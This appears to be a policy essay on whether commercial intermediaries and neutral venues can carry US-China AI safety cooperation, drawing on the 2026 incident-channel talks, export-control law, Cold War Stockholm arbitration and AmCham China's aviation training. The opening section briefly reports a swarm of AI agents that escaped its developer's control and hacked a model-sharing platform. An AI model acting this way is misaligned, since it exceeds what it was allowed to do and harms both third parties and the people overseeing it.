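# Can commercial intermediaries and neutral hubs carry AI safety cooperation between rivals?

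## What an intermediary can do, and what the United States and China now do directly

The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models, and each treats the other as its main competitor in the technology. A model from either country can harm both if it escapes its developer's control or helps a criminal group hack hospitals or design a pathogen. AI safety cooperation means working together or sharing work to prevent serious harm of this kind. It includes warning each other about incidents, exchanging test methods, running joint tests and setting shared research priorities.

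Governments can cooperate on AI safety directly or leave parts of the work to an intermediary, a body that carries contact, information or rules between two rivals without acting as either government. Chambers of commerce, standards bodies and private mediators have done this before. Rivals also use neutral hubs, which are jurisdictions that keep working relations with both sides and where both hold meetings, open offices, run tests or take disputes. Singapore, Hong Kong and Geneva are the usual candidates. It is an open question whether any intermediary or hub can carry technical safety work between Washington and Beijing, as opposed to talks about it.

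Safety knowledge is awkward to hand over. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) counts this among the year's unprecedented security incidents. If the platform had been Chinese, a quick warning from the American side could have told Beijing that the intruder was a company's runaway software and not an American intelligence service. This would have been valuable because governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation, as a speaker warned in a text from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. But the warning would also have revealed to a rival an embarrassing failure, what the agents could do,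 and a hole in somebody's defences that nobody had yet closed.

Sharing test methods raises a similar difficulty. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon needs hard questions and correct answers, and the answers contain some of the dangerous information. Good tests also help a company release its products sooner, so sharing test methods also helps a competitor.

The suspicion is specific. Lim and Kok reported that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China called the charge groundless. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* summarised the case made by American critics of dialogue, who expect Beijing to use safety talks as cover for complaints about export controls.

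### Five jobs

An intermediary can do five jobs for two rivals: host meetings, pass messages, write common rules, run or check tests, and settle disputes. These jobs differ mainly in how much secret information the intermediary has to see.

Hosting talks demands the least of an intermediary. The host needs a guest list, visas and a room, but it does not need to know how AI models work. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has convened unofficial talks with Tsinghua's centre since October 2019, as the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl said at Brookings (2025). Diplomats call such talks "Track 2", meaning that the participants are well connected but do not officially represent anyone. They can meet in a third country. In May 2024, around the time that officials of the two governments held their first AI dialogue in Geneva, American and Chinese experts met in Thailand, according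 to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

An intermediary can pass messages, as Algerian diplomats did between Washington and Tehran during the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981. In principle it can do this without reading them, but this works badly for a technical warning. The recipient will have questions, and an intermediary that answers them or vouches for the sender has to read and understand the message. Even if the message stays sealed, the intermediary learns that one side had urgent news on a particular night.

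The shipping container is a familiar example of common rules. The International Organization for Standardization published its dimensions in 1968 so that any port could handle any country's containers. People who write such rules work mostly from general engineering knowledge and publish the result. Few secrets leak, and only when a delegate's proposal reveals a problem that the delegate's employer has had. The AI equivalent is still modest. One joint product of the Brookings and Tsinghua talks is a bilateral glossary of AI terms, which China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) cites as part of the two countries' shared research infrastructure.

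An intermediary would find AI models harder to test than chemical samples. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends samples to approved laboratories in more than one country, so that no single government's chemists decide what a sample contains. An AI tester needs access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, and questions that probe its dangerous abilities, and governments guard both. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) reports that the US nuclear security agency has tested models from the American developer Anthropic for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. A June 2026 executive order classifies the benchmark for dangerous hacking ability itself, because the thresholds could reveal what American cyber operators can do. A foreign institute will not see that material, so it would have to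 bring its own tests and find developers on both sides willing to open their models to it.

The fifth job is arbitration. The settlement that ended the hostage crisis also set up a tribunal in The Hague, which has ruled on claims between Iran and the United States ever since. Arbitrators see whatever the parties file, which can include contracts, correspondence and engineering records. This gives them detailed information, but only about the dispute and only after the event. The parties control most of what arbitrators see, though a party that withholds a document may lose the case without it.

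Success at one of these jobs is therefore poor evidence that an intermediary can do another. For example, a city's record of hosting thirty AI conferences doesn't show that anyone would let a laboratory there examine an unreleased model, because that decision depends on things that conferences don't test.

### Capture and sanctions exposure

Two hazards recur in the history of such bodies. One is capture, in which a government, funder or group of companies steers an intermediary to serve its own interests instead of both sides. This seldom requires a direct order. Whoever pays the rent, appoints the chair, drafts the agenda or issues the visas already has considerable influence, and a testing body that depends on fees from the companies it tests has an obvious reason to be lenient with them.

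Capture by one side does more damage to some of an intermediary's jobs than to others. Rivals can still pass messages through an intermediary that favors one of them, as long as both know which one it favors and the messages arrive intact. But a test result from a laboratory under one side's influence is almost useless to the other.

Sanctions exposure is the risk that sanctions or export controls will forbid an intermediary from dealing with one side, or punish it for doing so. Even a fair intermediary can face this risk. For example, a testing institute in a third country could face it if it had a handful of American engineers, a grant from an American foundation, servers full of American chips, and a Chinese AI company among its members.

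Export controls are rules that require a licence to send or disclose goods, software or technology to certain countries, companies or people. The American ones, the Export Administration Regulations, attach to things more than to places:

1. An item of American origin stays under the regulations wherever in the world it goes. So do foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, and some that contain none but come out of American technology or equipment. The institute's servers are covered in its own basement.
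2. "Technology" includes know-how. Emailing a controlled design file counts as an export, and so does explaining it aloud to a foreign colleague in the same room. Information that anyone can freely obtain generally falls outside the rules, so a published test method can travel where an unpublished one might need a licence.
3. The Entity List, which the US Commerce Department keeps, names organisations to which controlled items may not go without a licence. For many of them the requirement extends to every item under the regulations, including quite ordinary ones, and officials start from a presumption of refusal. If the Chinese member is on the list, the institute may have to stop sending it American software or unpublished American technical data.
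4. Some rules follow people. American citizens, residents and companies need permission to support certain military and advanced chip-making activities in China even where no American item is involved, so the American engineers bring restrictions with them that their colleagues do not have.

The Entity List still allows a listed company's staff to attend a meeting, read a public document, or argue with an American in person. The trouble starts when the discussion turns to unpublished technical detail, though a cautious lawyer may advise staying away long before that point. (A later exemption covers some standards work.) The list also changes, so an intermediary cannot plan around it once and for all. According to a consensus text from a US-China dialogue, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026), the Trump administration continued to add Chinese companies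 in the first half of 2025.

These rules can also cover access to a model. Asia Society reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked them to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, because it feared that adversaries would break the model's safeguards. The model became available again on 1 July. An international institute testing it at the time would have had to exclude most of its staff from the work.

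Financial sanctions come from a different department, the Treasury, which bars Americans from doing business with anyone on its blocking list or with any company at least half owned by listed persons. If a foreign organisation deals with a listed party, its American staff and donors cannot take part. Its dollar payments usually pass through American banks, and a foreigner who causes an American bank to handle a forbidden payment also breaks American law. Under some programmes, the Treasury can sanction foreigners for dealing with a listed party even when the dealings have no American link. The Treasury and Commerce lists are separate, so payments to a Chinese company on the Commerce list can remain legal, though banks do not always observe the distinction.

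Chinese law also applies beyond China's borders. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers controlled items that Chinese citizens and organisations provide to foreigners, and it allows action against people outside China who break it. A licence is also required to export technologies listed in a separate catalogue, which includes some AI techniques. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without approval, which would matter to anyone arbitrating over an AI incident. Chinese authorities can also stop individuals, including foreigners, from leaving the country, so an engineer who works abroad but has family or business in China has reason to be careful.

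The two countries' rules can also conflict, and the institute may be unable to satisfy both, however neutral its intentions. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 prohibits organisations and individuals from carrying out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese ones, and lets the injured party sue in a Chinese court. The institute may therefore face a claim in China if it expels its Chinese member to satisfy the US government, and trouble in the United States if it keeps the member.

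### The official channel in 2026

An intermediary has most to offer where governments are not talking, and in 2026 the United States and China began talking directly about AI. An earlier effort, the Geneva meeting of May 2024, was short-lived and produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The American side complained about misuse of AI, and the Chinese side about chip controls. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

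The Geneva dialogue then lapsed when the US administration changed. Asia Society mainly blamed the dialogue's reliance on generalist diplomats and White House officials without technical institutions behind them. That may be right, but Geopolitechs described the new administration as lukewarm about such talks and far more interested in chips, which would probably have been enough to end the dialogue.

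The change of mood followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from the public. Trump and Xi discussed AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, and Trump told Fox News afterwards that he wanted some guardrails but found them hard to propose to a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called this a significant and neglected outcome of the summit. Washington issued no matching statement, and Lim and Kok wrote in September that the idea had been discussed in May but not formalised.

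On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Chinese state media mentioned only a discussion of issues relating to AI. Negotiators kept chip export controls out of that conversation, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

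The two governments reached agreement a few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington. A White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both on 26 September. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua continued to call it artificial intelligence.

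Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classed the arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so lowers the risk of accidental escalation. The arrangement has no enforcement or verification, and it doesn't restrain either side's AI development. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's centre, was more hopeful about much the same facts, telling Lim and Kok that such a mechanism doesn't need strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable.

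Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private body that has long helped the two countries communicate. The dialogue would include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, and either side could alert the other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that exchange happens, it would replace much of what a testing intermediary might have offered.

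Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the article doesn't mention military decisions or the incident channel. The two accounts are compatible, but only the American one contains a specific commitment, and it comes from one official's television interview.

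That same week the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to cover overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the large disputes still open. Neither government had explained by 28 November how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

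### What the governments have left open

Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stan found no definition in the White House fact sheet (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), and Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear what notice each side would give (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that public statements also did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

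*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written by Karson and Koh for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, is one proposal for filling the gaps. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent large-scale response. Slow deterioration does not count. The channel would carry only technical facts and would not address blame. Under one option, the State Department would lead the American side, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing advanced models. China's foreign ministry would be its counterpart, with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator, supplying technical knowledge.

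The pairing is sensible, but it faces what Asia Society calls the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the people who can evaluate a model mostly lack the authority to decide anything, and those with authority cannot do the evaluation. CAISI, for example, cannot hold back a release, and its agreements with developers are voluntary.

I would put the role of the companies ahead of both. Engineers at a developer will usually be the first to know that a model has misbehaved. For a warning to reach the right people in the other country, the company has to tell its own government, that government has to decide to tell the other, and the other has to tell any companies at risk. The hotline covers only the step between governments. Karson and Koh concede that incident reporting inside both countries remains underdeveloped, and Lim and Kok said that a key element, private-sector involvement,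 was still missing. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose including industry representatives in working groups under the main dialogue. Neither government has publicly committed to that.

A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. Karson and Koh recount that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese and an American military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the separate defence line need 48 hours' notice, and China left that line unused during the 2022 dispute over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the balloon affair of 2023. The silence was a way of showing displeasure, so better equipment would not fix it.

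The best argument for an intermediary is that a technical body with members in both countries might keep working when the governments have stopped talking to each other. Some evidence suggests that unofficial contact does last. China Focus argues that joint research on AI governance grew while official policy cooperation broke down. Kelly and Beall, two former US officials, describe in *Ahead of Beijing* how they quietly tested frameworks and built relationships in Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit. However, both accounts come from people who favour such work, and the contact that survived was mainly conversation and shared vocabulary. Neither account describes one side giving the other an urgent warning or an unreleased model.

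There are also arguments against using an intermediary. Karson and Koh want their channel to start as bilateral but stay open to broader participation later, because having few parties makes coordination easier and limits competing political agendas. A private body cannot order a company to shut a model down. Washington may also not want an intermediary. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue in September but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". An international institute with the right to inspect American models would probably conflict with that warning, but hosting talks in Singapore hardly would.

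So the work left for intermediaries is mostly to help with the definitions, connect companies, run tests that neither government would accept from the other, and keep some line of communication open during a quarrel. Past cases are a better guide than principle to whether they can do this. The same four questions apply to each of the cases that follow, which begin in the Cold War.

- What passed between the rivals? Invitations and communiqués are cheap. Accident data, unpublished test methods and binding decisions are not.
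- Did it survive tension? An arrangement that works only while relations are good adds little to an official channel that works at the same times.
- Who steered it? The answer takes in money, appointments and control of the agenda, as well as formal membership.
- What did sanctions or export controls do to it? They may have missed it entirely, driven out one side's members, or forced it to change its rules, its funding or its address.

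## The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce and US-Soviet trade disputes

A company selling machinery abroad has to agree with its buyer in advance on who will judge any dispute, and usually neither side trusts the other's courts. With commercial arbitration, their contract sends disputes to private judges, called arbitrators, whom both sides help choose. The arbitrators' decision, called an award, is binding. Under the New York Convention, a 1958 UN treaty, courts in each member country must enforce awards made in the others, with a few exceptions. Both the United States and the Soviet Union joined the treaty.

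The parties also choose a place, or seat, whose law governs the procedure and whose courts hear any challenge to the award. Many use an arbitration institute, which keeps the file, collects the fees and names an arbitrator if a party refuses to. The institute does not decide the case. A body that can name an arbitrator in this way is called an appointing authority. Without one, a reluctant defendant could stall a case by not naming an arbitrator.

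During the Cold War, the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce, a Swedish business association with its own arbitration institute, settled disputes in trade between the United States and the Soviet Union. Settling disputes is the last of the five jobs that an intermediary can do.

Most of the chamber's history was written by people with a stake in it. The fullest account, *East Meets West in Stockholm* (Magnusson and Petrik, 2019), is by the institute's own secretary general and legal counsel. The American lawyer Howard Holtzmann and the Swedish lawyer Gillis Wetter, who wrote about the arrangement in its first years, had both helped to build it. The Russian lawyer Alexander Muranov, who was more distant from it, wrote in *The Forgotten Bilateral Arbitration Agreement Between Sweden and The USSR* (Wolters Kluwer, 2010) that Stockholm was probably the city where most of the arbitrations involving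 Russia were heard, and traced this to Soviet times. His view supports the institute's account of its own importance, though he was writing long after the rivalry had ended.

### From Moscow to a third country

The chamber began as Sweden's half of a symmetrical arrangement with the Soviet Union, not as a neutral. In September 1940 the two countries signed an agreement on goods and payments that let their traders take disputes to arbitration. Each party named an arbitrator. If a Swedish defendant failed to name one, the Stockholm chamber did so, and the Soviet chambers of commerce did the same for Soviet defendants. Neutrality came in only with the chairman. If the two arbitrators could not agree on one, they left the choice to a draw among five people from neutral countries, whom the Swedish trade ministry and the Soviet trade office in Stockholm had approved. The case took place in Sweden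 or the Soviet Union, depending on the claimant's nationality. The system was still in use in 1980, when one such draw at the chamber was photographed; Magnusson and Petrik reproduce the picture.

American companies had no such agreement to rely on. According to Holtzmann, in *Dispute Resolution Procedures in East-West Trade*, Soviet trading organisations, which were arms of the state, at first insisted on arbitration in Moscow before a commission that in practice appointed only Soviet arbitrators. Holtzmann conceded that Americans generally thought the commission fair. The Soviet organisations then offered arbitration in the defendant's country, but he saw problems with that too. It tempted each party to manoeuvre until the other had to sue, and if both had claims, they might need two sets of proceedings because each was a defendant. In the early 1970s, contracts began to name a third country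 instead, often Sweden.

The US and Soviet governments recommended third-country arbitration in a trade agreement they signed in 1972, but the agreement never took effect. The American Arbitration Association, a private non-profit organisation, and the USSR Chamber of Commerce and Industry then took over the work of promoting such arbitration.

American lawyers knew little about Swedish arbitration at the time and did not have an accurate English translation of the statute. The association approached the Soviet chamber before asking the Stockholm chamber for help, because the Soviet side might otherwise have suspected the Americans of learning how to beat Russians in Swedish arbitrations. That suspicion would have embarrassed Sweden and perhaps ruined it as a venue. From 1973 the two organisations sent Stockholm a joint list of questions. A group of Swedish judges, professors and practising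 lawyers answered them, and the Stockholm chamber published the results in English in 1977. Sweden also amended its Arbitration Act in 1976 so that some provisions the study had found inconvenient for foreigners no longer applied to international cases.

Wetter's *East Meets West in Sweden* explains that both blocs chose Sweden partly because it was non-aligned. Wetter also credited Swedish lawyers with a cool and dispassionate attitude to international disputes, though he was a lawyer himself.

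### How the Optional Clause worked

After four years of talks among the three organisations, the American association and the Soviet chamber exchanged letters in New York on 12 January 1977 recommending a model clause for contracts. They called it the Optional Clause, and nobody had to use it. A company and a Soviet trading organisation could copy it into their contract or refer to it in a shorter form, and from then on it bound them like any other term. If a dispute followed, the procedure was this:

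1. The arbitration took place in Sweden under rules that the UN Commission on International Trade Law had adopted in April 1976. American and Soviet lawyers had both helped to draft these rules, so a party that proposed them could not easily be accused of promoting its own country's. They were not a treaty and needed no ratification.
2. Each party named one arbitrator. If the defendant had not done so within 15 days, the choice passed to the American association or the Soviet chamber, whichever was the defendant's own. If that body was also slow, the Stockholm chamber chose.
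3. The two arbitrators had 30 days to agree on a third, who would preside. If they failed, the Stockholm chamber sent both parties a list of 18 lawyers and judges on whom the American and Soviet bodies had already agreed. It held six Swedes, six people from Eastern Europe outside the Soviet Union, and six from Western countries other than the United States.
4. Each party could strike out up to nine names and rank the others. The chamber then appointed someone whom neither had struck out, taking the rankings into account. If none of these people would or could serve, it chose an outsider who was neither American nor Soviet.
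5. If the parties could not agree on a single language, they used both Russian and English for the pleadings, hearings and award. They had to translate other documents only if the arbitrators told them to.

Holtzmann considered the case where both parties were as suspicious as possible. The American party would strike the six East Europeans and three Swedes, the Soviet party would strike the six Westerners and three Swedes, and the chamber would choose from the remaining Swedes. (This works only if the two parties strike some of the same Swedes. Otherwise the list is empty, and the chamber presumably has to look outside it.) Holtzmann did not expect this to be the usual outcome, because the foreigners on the list were well known and respected.

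This left little room for capture. The chamber chose an arbitrator only when the parties had failed to do so, and it normally chose from a list of names that both countries had approved. The American and Soviet bodies reviewed the list every year, and at their first review, in The Hague in September 1978, they left it unchanged. Arbitration institutes get most of their income from the parties' fees, so the chamber did not need a grant from either government to stay open.

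The clause drew attention to the UN rules as well as to Sweden. A note to the published text, *American Arbitration Association-U.S.S.R. Chamber of Commerce and Industry* (1977), describes the clause as the first major use of those rules. Holtzmann reported that China's trade promotion council had sent a delegation to look at the Stockholm chamber's facilities, and that Chinese officials saw no legal or policy bar to arbitration in a third country.

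### Why so few cases came

Hardly anyone invoked the clause at first. Wetter could list only three East-West arbitrations in Sweden without a Swedish party, and none involved an American. One was between a West German and an East German party, one between an Italian and a Soviet party, and one between a French and a Soviet party. Two of the three settled. Magnusson and Petrik counted only five of the institute's arbitrations between 1980 and 1990 that involved Soviet parties. The true number of Stockholm cases may be somewhat higher, because parties can arbitrate without an institute, and those cases would not appear in its archive.

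Holtzmann's evidence counts against the explanation that hardly anybody used the clause in contracts. He understood that American and Soviet traders had adopted it quite widely, though not universally, within about two years. The Soviet organisation that dealt in copyrights used it regularly, apparently because the business was new and had no old contract forms. At a 1978 meeting of the US-USSR Trade Council's legal committee, participants reported that the clause helped negotiators avoid an impasse.

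Disputes were also rare everywhere, including in Moscow, where the Soviet commission reported only four awards for or against parties from non-socialist countries between 1978 and 1981. The West accounted for less than 34 per cent of Soviet foreign trade in 1980, and a state monopoly conducted all Soviet foreign trade, so there were few Soviet parties to sue. If Western companies had been avoiding Stockholm, there should have been more cases elsewhere.

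It is harder to show that the clause made contracts possible. Wetter said that both sides had long recognised that large deals needed a satisfactory way to resolve disputes, which is plausible for a plant that takes years to build. But many contracts already named Sweden before 1977. The clause probably saved the parties to later contracts some weeks of argument and gave cautious lawyers a text that both countries had approved, a useful but much smaller effect than creating the trade. A credible tribunal may also have encouraged parties to settle quietly. That effect would leave no cases to count, so the low numbers neither confirm it nor rule it out.

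Russian cases peaked after the Cold War. Between 1992 and 1995 the institute received 40 to 50 new ones a year, more than half of its caseload. Many arose from the Soviet collapse, when state banks failed, the currency lost its value and buyers stopped paying debts they admitted they owed. Most of these cases ended in settlement or withdrawal, and the archive holds only 38 final awards on the merits from the period. The number of new cases later settled at 10 to 15 a year. The chamber was therefore busiest with Russian disputes when Russia and the West were on unusually good terms, but it relied on habits and contacts it had built up during the Cold War.

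### The embassy full of microphones

According to Magnusson and Petrik, one of the first cases under the clause was about the new American embassy in Moscow. The two governments had signed an agreement in December 1972 on how each would build in the other's capital. American Embassy Moscow's *About the Embassy* says the Soviet side was to supply the materials and build the foundations and structure, while the Americans supervised the rest and finished the top four floors. ADST, which publishes American diplomats' recollections, describes the result as nearly useless and infested with microphones.

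In *Embassy Moscow*, Henry Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, reported that Americans first learned of the listening devices in 1980 and confirmed them in 1982 and 1983. Work on the main building still continued until August 1985.

Part of the dispute was over ordinary construction problems. *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the Soviet contractor had too few skilled craftsmen, delivered materials late, prepared the site badly and missed its schedule. It also found that the most expensive contract changes came from America's own revisions to security. In October 1988, Washington presented Moscow with claims for $29 million over poor work and delays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bills Soviets for $29 Million on Embassy Building*. Officials were still considering a further bill for the bugging,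 and Reagan said the building would have to be torn down.

The claims did reach Stockholm. Independent confirmation comes from an American law firm's list of its lawyers' past cases, AGG's *State-to-State Disputes*. It includes a claim by the United States before the Stockholm chamber, first against the Soviet Union and then against Russia, for the bugging and for other breaches of the construction agreements. (The 1972 agreement was older than the Optional Clause, so the clause presumably came in through a later contract.)

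The case was settled in 1992. In June of that year Russia also signed a new construction agreement that let Americans build to their own design with their own materials. They took the tower down to its sixth-floor slab, added four new floors and a penthouse, and cleared it for use in May 2000. The embassy's chronology attributes the 1992 agreement to long negotiation and does not mention the arbitration.

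Magnusson and Petrik quote the Swedish arbitration scholar Kaj Hobér, who saw the case as proof of what arbitration can do even in a period as tense as the Cold War. That is rather generous. Arbitration gave the two governments somewhere to take a bitter legal claim, but it did not make the building usable, and they settled only after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. It seems likely that the new Russian government's wish for better relations did more to bring about the settlement than the tribunal did.

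The bugging claim was also riskier to prove than the claim for late materials. To prove it in detail, the United States would have had to describe the devices it had found, and the KGB could then have worked out which ones it had missed. Hyde wrote that American experts had trouble understanding the network's technology and strategy, and that they could learn more by dismantling the building piece by piece. A government in that position has a good reason to settle, or to argue mainly about construction issues such as concrete. The victim of an AI-enabled intrusion would face the same problem before any tribunal.

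### Sanctions and the courts at either end

Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 brought the first EU sanctions that seriously affected the chamber's Russian business. The institute stressed from the start that the parties could still arbitrate in Sweden. It had a commercial reason to say this, but its caseload supports the claim. Russia-related cases doubled in 2014–2016, with Russian parties both suing and being sued. Two of the largest disputes were between the Russian gas company Gazprom and Ukraine's Naftogaz. Gazprom lost overall, challenged the outcome in the Swedish courts, and paid about $2.9 billion in December 2019 as part of a wider deal on gas transit.

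Other winners found it much harder to collect, because an award is worth little until a court will seize assets to enforce it. The German investor Franz Sedelmayer won an arbitration against Russia in Stockholm in 1998, after losing $2.3 million in a joint project with the Russian authorities. The Moscow Times (2014) reported that Sweden's Supreme Court lifted the immunity of a Russian state building in 2011 and that the Swedish enforcement authority put it up for sale in September 2014. Sweden, the neutral venue for the arbitration, was now also selling the building, and the Russian foreign ministry called this an infringement of its sovereign diplomatic property.

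Enforcing awards inside Russia raised separate problems. A 1993 protocol kept the arbitration articles of the 1940 agreement in force. Muranov warned that these articles let Russian courts refuse an award on wider grounds than the New York Convention does, including conflict with the country's "state legal principles". Another lawyer, Leonila Guglya, replied that the articles would seldom matter because they covered only disputes between Swedish and Russian parties.

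Russia then went much further with a law of June 2020, which gives its commercial courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes that involve sanctioned Russian parties or arise from sanctions, unless a treaty or the parties' contract provides otherwise. Even if the contract names Stockholm, the Russian courts can take the case if sanctions keep the Russian party from getting justice there. They can order the opponent to drop the foreign case, and to pay a sum as large as the claim if it carries on. In December 2021 the Russian Supreme Court ruled on a dispute that a Polish tram maker had taken to the Stockholm institute. It held that the law covers a Russian company if it is under sanctions, and that the company doesn't have to prove that Stockholm would treat it unfairly.

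The EU's sanctions after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also complicated arbitration. In March the EU banned most dealings with a list of Russian state-owned companies, which left lawyers unsure whether an arbitration institute could take a fee from one. In July it added an exception for transactions strictly necessary for access to courts or arbitration in a member state. In October it banned legal advice to Russian companies, with a similar exception for proceedings. EU rules also forbid satisfying certain claims over contracts that sanctions have disrupted, so a Russian company may be able to argue its case in Stockholm but not collect. In December 2024 the EU barred its members' courts from recognising rulings made under the Russian law of 2020.

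A company can therefore hold a Stockholm award that Russian courts ignore while its opponent holds a Russian judgment that European courts ignore. The institute did not cause this problem and could not fix it by acting differently. Both blocs had picked Sweden because it was non-aligned, but it joined the EU in 1995 and NATO in 2024, and now helps impose the sanctions. Magnusson and Petrik's figures end in April 2019, so they don't show how many Russian parties still bring disputes to Stockholm.

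### What the chamber did not carry

The American and Soviet sides learned how Swedish arbitration worked from answers to questions they had written together, which the Stockholm chamber published in a book that anybody could buy. This gave neither side an advantage, which is a large part of why they could work on this together.

Western companies passed technology and skills directly to Soviet buyers, as far as their governments' export controls allowed. Wetter described the typical East-West project as a huge industrial complex that required such transfers over many years. The chamber appeared only in the contract's arbitration clause, in case of a dispute. None of the accounts describes the chamber passing a design, a test method or an accident report from one bloc to the other.

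## The American Chamber of Commerce in China and aviation safety

The American Chamber of Commerce in China (AmCham China) is an association of American companies with its head office in Beijing. Since 2004 it has housed the U.S.-China Aviation Cooperation Program, which teaches Chinese officials, airlines and airports how Americans run a safe aviation system. This is a rare case of a chamber of commerce carrying technical safety knowledge between the two countries. The Stockholm chamber, by contrast, had little to do with the technology its users traded.

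### One office for the regulator to call

In the 1990s American aviation companies each courted China's regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), without coordinating with US agencies. Joe Tymczyszyn, who represented the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at the embassy in Beijing, told AmCham China that the CAAC found it too confusing to deal with every US business separately. He also worried that the Europeans, whose companies and governments sold aircraft together, "were kicking our butts."

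This account of what the regulator wanted comes from an American who had his own reasons to want the same thing. It is still believable, because an official who needs a course on air traffic control does not want to start by choosing among a dozen suppliers, each hoping to teach it with its own equipment.

Talks began over a Peking duck dinner in 2003. The US Trade and Development Agency (USTDA) joined them. It pays for studies and training abroad that help American companies win export orders. In April 2004 it signed a memorandum with the CAAC pledging support for the new programme, according to USTDA's *Focus on Aviation Modernization and Financing in China*. Yang Yuanyuan, then head of the CAAC, asked first for courses for promising managers.

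About 36 American companies belong to the programme, as do the US Embassy, the Department of Transportation and the Transportation Security Administration. According to AmCham China, the programme's two chairs are the FAA's senior representative in the region and the president of Boeing China. The CAAC endorsed the programme but is not a member. It appears among the "friends and partners", along with Chinese airlines, airports and the state aircraft maker AVIC. Although the chamber is private, a US government official co-chairs the programme, so it is an intermediary only in a loose sense.

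The companies, the FAA and USTDA shared the cost. A USTDA grant of $1.266 million in October 2005 paid for part of the programme, according to AviationPros' *U.S., China Sign Aviation Cooperation Agreement* (2005). USTDA gave another $1 million for the fourth phase in June 2008, with matching funds from others, according to its *Special Feature Archive* (2008). It put its total over the first five phases at more than $5.5 million. Much of the companies' share was staff time, because American pilots, engineers and managers did a good deal of the teaching.

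The agency expected a return, and by its own count the first four phases led directly to $720 million of American exports. Member companies reported that the programme had helped with a further $6 billion of sales. These figures may be too high, because Chinese airlines were buying hundreds of aircraft in those years and would have bought many of them from Boeing anyway, and both the agency and the companies had reasons to count generously. But even if the true figure were a tenth as large, the training would have been an inexpensive way to promote American exports.

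USTDA later helped to set up similar programmes at the chamber for energy (2009) and health (2011).

### What the Chinese side learned

Most of the early work was training. One course gave rising managers in Chinese aviation, most of them under 40, intensive classes with American mentors and then flew them to the United States. About 270 people had joined it by its ninth class. A second course covered air traffic management. By June 2016, when USTDA signed a grant for the programme's twelfth phase, the two courses had trained more than 1,300 Chinese aviation leaders, according to the World Trade Center of Greater Philadelphia (2016).

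American specialists also worked on the crowded airspace around Shanghai. USTDA paid for a study of how severe weather reduces the number of flights an area can handle. The study used forecasting and modelling technology from a Maryland company.

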